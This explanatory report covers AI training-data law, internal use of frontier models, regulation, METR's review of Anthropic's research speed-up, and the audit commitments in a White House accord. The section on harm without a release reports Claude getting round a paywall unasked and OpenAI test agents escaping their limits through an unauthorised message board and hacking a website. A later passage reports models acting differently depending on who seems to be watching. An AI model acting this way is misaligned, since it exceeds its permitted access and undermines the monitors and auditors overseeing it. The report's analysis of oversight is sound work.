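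### When the wrong follows the model into use

A company can obtain data unlawfully, and the resulting model may still be lawful to use. American copyright law treats the two issues separately. It allows some copying without permission as "fair use", depending partly on what the copier does with the work and whether this harms the market for it.

In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training the Claude models on books and scanning printed books that Anthropic had bought were both fair use. But he ruled that downloading more than seven million pirated books to keep in a permanent library was not. Anthropic would have faced the piracy claim even if it had never trained a model. Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria also found fair use, but mainly because the plaintiffs had offered too little evidence of harm to the market for their books. He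 warned that training on copyrighted works without permission would often be illegal.

Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (The Rio Times, November 2026) reports that the settlement received final approval in July 2026. Anthropic agreed to destroy the pirated files but did not have to delete its models, so its customers could keep using them.

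ROSS Intelligence lost its case over the training itself. It had built a legal search tool to compete with Westlaw, a legal database, using training material from a contractor that had drawn on Westlaw's case summaries. ROSS closed in 2021, and on 29 September 2026 a federal appeals court ruled that the training was not fair use. The court distinguished ROSS's tool from generative AI, so the ruling doesn't settle whether training generative AI on copyrighted work is fair use. If the tool maker in the hiring example trained its tool on a competitor's copyrighted scoring guides, its case would be closer to ROSS's than to Anthropic's, and buying the guides through a contractor might not protect it.

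The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection regulator, has gone further and made some companies delete models. The photo app company Everalbum used customers' pictures to develop face recognition after misleading them about it. A 2021 settlement required it to delete the resulting models as well as data. A 2022 settlement imposed a similar duty on WW, formerly Weight Watchers, whose app had collected children's data without their parents' permission. Deletion stops a company from profiting from data it misused, but it also affects customers. If a regulator made the model company delete its language model, the hiring tool would stop working until its maker found another model, and training a replacement could use another 24 GWh of electricity.

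In Europe, unlawful use of personal data can create duties for the customer too. The European Data Protection Board addressed this in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024 at the request of Ireland's regulator. Under the opinion, a model counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting someone's personal data from it is insignificant. Storing numbers instead of text does not automatically make it anonymous. The opinion also covers what happens if the developer had no lawful basis for using the data.

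| Situation | Consequence for later use |
|---|---|
| The model still contains personal data, and its developer uses it | The regulator decides case by case whether the original breach makes this unlawful |
| The model still contains personal data, and another company uses it | That company should have made an appropriate check of how the developer obtained the data |
| The developer made the model anonymous before anyone used it | The original breach should not make later use unlawful |

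Making the model anonymous does not excuse the original breach. Regulators can still fine the developer and order it to erase the dataset or, in serious cases, the model. Any new personal data that people put into the model, such as applicants' CVs, needs its own lawful basis.

### What the supermarket can ask for

The supermarket can get the best evidence about the data that the tool maker collected itself, which in the hiring example was ten years of hiring decisions from a warehouse firm. The supermarket could ask for a list of sources with their dates, licences and legal bases for use, and for what the firm had told its applicants. It could also ask an auditor to check a sample against the original records. Suppose there are 40,000 applications and the auditor finds no fault in a random 300. If 1 per cent or more of the applications were faulty, the auditor would have had less than a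 5 per cent chance of finding none. The supermarket could reasonably rely on this result, provided the auditor chose the sample and saw the originals.

It will learn much less about the underlying language model. It can read the model company's EU summary and look for court rulings or regulators' findings against the company. If it operates in the EU, these steps would also help show that it made the check the Board expects. It can ask the company which lists of abuse images it used, when it last ran the comparison, and whether it kept the source of each match. A specific, dated answer is better than "we may filter illegal content", though only someone with access to the data could confirm it.

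The supermarket's contract should also cover what happens if things go wrong. The tool maker could promise to report any finding against the model company within a week, and to replace the model within a month if a regulator orders its deletion. Either supplier might offer an indemnity, a promise to cover the supermarket's costs if a copyright owner sues. An indemnity is worth having, but a company can offer one without knowing where its data came from, so the supermarket shouldn't treat it as evidence that the data was lawfully obtained.

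## Who checks a powerful model before it is released?

The supermarket's contract covers a language model already on sale. By the time the supermarket signs, the model company's staff may have been using a stronger one for months. The company itself does most of the checks on the stronger model. Governments and non-profit evaluators test some unreleased models, but usually only with the company's consent, and the few laws that cover a company's internal use of its models rely mainly on the company's own reports.

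Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests the world's most capable models before deployment, according to a minister's answer of 3 December in UK Parliament's *USA* (2026). But companies can refuse, and Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* describes a similar arrangement in the United States, where President Trump in June 2026 ordered a voluntary government review of models before release.

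### Why companies use their strongest models in-house first

Companies delay releasing new models partly out of caution. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, an Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) guide by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, explains that leading companies spend weeks or months testing and adjusting a new model before they consider releasing it. Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with advanced hacking abilities, was available inside the company for at least six weeks before the public heard of it.

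*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes companies using their own models internally to write code, analyse experiments and do other work that would otherwise need scarce and expensive experts. Staff often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request because developers have left out the refusals built into the public version. They may also let a model read private code, run programs on the company's servers or start training runs. The internal model can therefore be more dangerous than the public version, even if the two are equally capable.

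A company can also delay a model's release or decide not to release it. The MP whose question prompted the minister's answer referred to Anthropic's decision to pause the release of its next model. Pausing a release protects customers, but it doesn't by itself stop staff from using the model.

### Harm without a release

A thief who copied an unreleased model's weights could run it without the company's safeguards. Kwon and Casper expect foreign governments to be among those who try to steal weights. Good security costs money and slows researchers down, so a company racing its competitors has a reason to accept weaker security.

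Insiders can also misuse a model. Suppose an engineer at the model company can give an internal model access to customers' stored files. The engineer could use the model to find a former partner's CV among the supermarket's job applications, and the applicant would never know.

A model with wide access can do unintended damage. During an internal statistics project at Anthropic, Claude got round a paywall to collect vote counts from the state of Georgia without being asked to. Anthropic confirmed this and said Claude had not reached any individual voter's records, according to a summary published alongside Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). A worse case occurred in July 2026. In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), the chair of the science committee describes how several OpenAI agents, which were being tested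 rather than used in a product, escaped the test's limits by communicating through an unauthorised message board and hacked the website Hugging Face.

Companies monitor their internal agents to catch such behaviour, but the monitoring can fail. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring system and found weaknesses in the version in use until 21 July. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected its working systems, but Bot Mutiny notes that METR has not verified this.

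Faster research is a different kind of risk because it weakens the checks on all the other risks. Suppose thorough testing takes three months and a company finishes a much stronger model every twelve. If its models help it work twice as fast, the next model arrives three months after testing ends. At four times the original pace, the next model arrives the day testing ends, and at any faster pace the testers fall further behind with each model.

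### What the rules require

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice all deal with internal use. SB 53 and RAISE are state laws on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. The Code sets out how companies that sign it will meet their duties under the AI Act. The table follows Kwon and Casper's reading of all three as they stood in January 2026.

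| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A large developer uses a frontier model "extensively" inside the company | The same, if the model has some connection with New York | A model with systemic risk falls under the AI Act |
| Assessment | Catastrophic risks from internal use, including a model getting round oversight | The same | Systemic risks over the model's whole life, and again after a material change |
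| Report | A summary every quarter; serious incidents within 15 days | A summary every quarter; serious incidents within 72 hours | A general description of safety processes; a detailed report only when the model goes on the market; serious incidents |
| Recipient | California's Office of Emergency Services | An office in New York's Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office |
| Outside check | None on whether the summary is accurate | None on whether the summary is accurate | Mostly the company's own reporting, though the AI Office can ask for more documents |

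Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York makes large developers register every two years, so its officials at least know which companies to watch. California has no register, but it protects employees who work on these risks if they report a danger. Each state could benefit from adopting the other's measure.

It is less certain that European rules apply to a model the company never sells, but Kwon and Casper largely agree with Pistillo that they usually do. The AI Act's explanatory text treats a model as on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. A company that connects a model to its own code and tools has probably done this.

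### Three gaps, and a common report

Kwon and Casper find that the American and European rules share three weaknesses, one of which is unclear scope. Neither state law defines "extensively", so a company would have to guess whether the word covers 20 researchers who use a model all day or 3,000 employees who each ask it one question a week. A company that would rather not report also has a reason to call its use research.

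The rules also rely on a model staying much the same between checks. Internal models are less likely to do so than public ones, because staff may welcome daily changes that customers would complain about. Suppose a company assesses an internal model and then makes a change every day that improves its abilities by half a per cent. After 90 days the model is about 57 per cent better. If the company's policy requires a new assessment only after a single change of 5 per cent or more, the company still does not have to reassess the model. Under all three sets of rules, the company largely decides what counts as a significant change.

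The third weakness is that regulators can't find out much independently. When a product is on sale, users complain about it, researchers test it and journalists write about it. Regulators have no such evidence about an internal model. California and New York receive summaries without the underlying test results, and have no technical means of checking the summaries.

Kwon and Casper set out possible remedies without choosing among them. Regulators could base duties on what a model does, such as handling sensitive systems or doing work the company relies on. This would target the risk well, but officials would again depend on the company to tell them what the model does. Regulators could instead base duties on a computing threshold, which is easier to verify but would catch some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones. They could also require permanent records of changes, or send inspectors.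 American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site, and drug companies have to submit trial plans before testing drugs on people, so confidential oversight before sale is possible in other industries with secrets to protect.

IAPS proposes a more modest step, a standard report that would satisfy California, New York and the EU. Maheshwari and colleagues want a company to write one whenever it starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, and to argue why that use is safe. The report would focus on the most capable or riskiest internal model and cover three risk factors. Details about insider threats would mostly go to regulators in confidence.

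A report required for each new model should arrive sooner than one published on a fixed schedule, and a shared format would let a regulator compare companies. However, the company would still write the report and decide which models were "substantially" more capable. The report's accuracy would remain uncertain unless someone outside the company examined the evidence.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

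In the most informative public case so far, METR examined internal evidence at Anthropic in 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Its evaluators, equivalent to roughly two and a half full-time employees, were at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny reports that they held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

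Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR got more access than it had expected. METR saw scores for unreleased models but neither asked for nor got the chance to try the models themselves. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and halfway through it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between making models more capable and making them safer. METR also disclosed that Anthropic had offered a job to a member of METR's team, who turned it down. A colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work.

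Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. These are tasks with clear instructions and results that someone can grade. The estimates behind the conclusion vary a good deal.

| Basis | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 |
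| Main analysis of benchmark scores | 1.9 times, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Other ways of analysing the scores | From 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The same analysis with all developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| Anthropic staff's informal votes on their own productivity | 12 times |

The figure of 1.9 means that Anthropic's models improved almost as much in one year as they previously had in two. The staff votes did not measure this rate of improvement. An engineer who sets up an experiment in an afternoon instead of two days may still wait two weeks for the computers, and the experiment may fail. METR treated the votes as very loose evidence.

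METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up. It guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the speed-up by October. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though researchers had seen early signs of it doing so.

The published version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits much of the evidence. The report explains that Anthropic could remove any information that was not already public, while METR could disclose any removals and whether its findings depended on the removed material. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said this was confidential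 information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

Some of the assessment is still reliable. All the benchmark estimates are above 1, and Anthropic, which has seen everything, broadly agrees with the result. White (2026) says so on the company's behalf in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, a letter to a parliamentary committee dated 4 December. The claim that progress sped up is therefore well supported, and a rough doubling of its pace is plausible. The 80 per cent figure is an informed guess that outsiders cannot check. The assessment provides no evidence on how Anthropic divides its computing, and little on whether the gains extend to open-ended work.

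The same access let METR compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In August the company had told the public that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators. The public version gave little indication that the figure was so close to two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models carried a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

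An earlier review, by METR (2026) in May, was more critical of the evidence. It examined Anthropic's February risk report, which relied partly on a staff survey. The sample was small, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion that the risk was very low, but mainly because of other evidence that had appeared since. A regulator who received only a quarterly summary could not have found the miscounted answer.

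### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed an accord with President Trump on the safety of frontier models. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the accord as a continuation of self-regulation. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* lists four layers: controls on the models, an internal team that monitors them, independent audits, and board oversight. The accord leaves room for federal legislation later.

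The accord also gives internal auditors a role. In most large companies, an internal audit team checks whether other departments follow the rules and reports to the board so that those departments can't easily suppress its findings. According to Sina Finance's *白宫人工智能协议* (2026), under the accord an independent board committee oversees and receives reports from the team that runs the controls, the internal auditors, and the external auditors.

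At the model company, for example, the controls team might decide that an internal model needs a manager's approval before it can change the company's security software. An internal auditor could pick 60 such changes at random and find that nobody had approved four of them. The auditor would not need to understand how the model works. An outside auditor could repeat the test and would have less to fear from the manager who should have approved them. The internal audit that Raji and colleagues proposed instead examines one product before launch, and a company could use both kinds.

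The accord had no dates at first. In early December the six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to some, which Stan (2026) sets out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Deadline | What each company will do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an auditor from outside |
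| 31 December 2026 | Say which technical safety controls it plans, and by when |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards of its own for these controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have independent board members meet as a committee and check compliance |

The commitments are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish their work. A company could sign a contract on 31 December, agree on the scope in the spring and receive a report in 2028 without missing a deadline. Oddly, the auditors also arrive a month before the standards are due. They may help to write better standards, but they would then be judging their own advice. If each company writes its own minimum standards, a company with low ones will find it easier to pass, much as a firm can set its own limit on unfair scores and then get an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

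### State laws and federal bills

Some states have gone further than the accord. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes measures that lawmakers in Illinois, California and Virginia passed in 2026. The Coalition is an advocacy group that advised on some of the measures, so it is not a neutral judge of how well they will work.

| Measure | Status | What it does |
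|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted in 2026 | Requires frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, with rules on keeping and publishing the results |
| California SB 813 | Enacted in 2026 | Has a state agency convene working groups to set standards for auditors |
| California AB 1405 | Enacted in 2026 | Creates a register and bars anyone not on it from offering or carrying out AI audits |
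| Virginia HB 797 | Enacted in 2026 | Has a state commission study how to license auditors and recommend a law |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Federal bill from 2025 | Would let the Energy Department request code, training data and weights, and would ban release by developers that did not comply |

Illinois requires developers to buy an audit, while California's two measures deal with who may sell one. Together they would address much of the criticism of the accord. But if each state has only its own rules, the audits Illinois requires could be done by weak auditors, and California could have good auditors whom no developer has to hire.

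The federal bill would give officials far better access than any of the state laws, but Kwon and Casper point out that its main penalty, a ban on release, would do little to deter a company that wants to keep a model to itself. Officials would also need to know that a secret model existed before they could ask for its weights.

Members of Congress have since proposed stronger measures, none of which is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three that would set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, so a company could still use a model internally for months without approval. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies, so it seems more likely to cover internal use.

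### Are the audits worth having?

The main argument for outside auditors is that there is no other independent source of information about an unreleased model. Applicants, journalists or students may eventually notice that a hiring tool is unfair, but nobody outside a model company can notice problems in a model they don't know exists. Auditors could also help companies that want to slow down. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for companies to slow the improvement of their models. Each company would want proof that its rivals had slowed down too. To provide it, Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside the companies, with access similar to that of the companies' own risk staff and a right to publish.

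Critics of the accord complain that anyone can call themselves an auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) adds that a credible market would protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. Both critics would gain from strict rules, since Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, and the other critic audits technology companies. They may still be right, because auditors of Gujarat's factories behaved badly when nobody checked them. But a rule that only accredited accounting or security firms may do this work could exclude METR, which found the discrepancy in Anthropic's figures.

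Expertise is harder to supply by rule. Desai thinks the work needs both people who understand how models behave and people who can examine a company's controls, and that neither group can do everything. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team. By that standard, METR's two and a half people were far too few, but they were enough for one well-chosen question. An auditor with a small team would probably do better to choose a few questions than to inspect the whole company superficially.

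Auditors who work inside a company for months may come to like it. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law who runs a consultancy, calls Amodei's plan "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Chiodo makes the same complaint but also wants auditors to have access to people more than to documents, which is difficult from a distance. Changing the auditors regularly would help, as it does in factories. Paying them from a central fund would reduce their financial dependence on the company, but they may depend on it in other ways. METR takes no fee from Anthropic, yet it relies on AI companies for access and free use of their models, and has acknowledged that it could lose access later if it criticises redactions.

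There is also no agreed standard for a rigorous audit of a frontier model. Even without one, auditors can check who has access to a model's weights, whether managers approved each change and whether the company reported an incident on time, but they have no settled method for deciding whether a model would deceive its makers. An audit report with separate findings on these subjects would be more useful than a single verdict that the company's controls were adequate.

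Models are harder to audit if they behave differently for the people testing them. In August, researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, gave frontier models the same tasks but varied who appeared to be asking. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer people from AI labs more cautiously. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do. Chiodo suggests sampling a model's behaviour when it has no sign that anyone is watching. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, replies that this won't reveal new problems before they happen. Auditors probably need both this sampling and tests that look for problems in advance. They probably also need to visit more often, because if Anthropic's pace really has doubled, Illinois's yearly audit will have to cover what used to be two years of progress.

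Redaction may be the easiest of these problems to reduce. Amodei's plan would let Anthropic withhold proprietary information but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Edwards doubts that this distinction will be kept, because what to withhold is "a political and commercial question". Readers can't tell which kind of information has been redacted, but a third party who saw the full text in confidence could. In its December letter Anthropic accepted that its redactions made METR's work hard to verify, but still refused to give the House of Commons business committee the full assessment. The committee's chair replied the same day in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (Byrne, 2026), asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. The committee might need help to interpret it, since METR says that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible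 interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers are unsure what it means.
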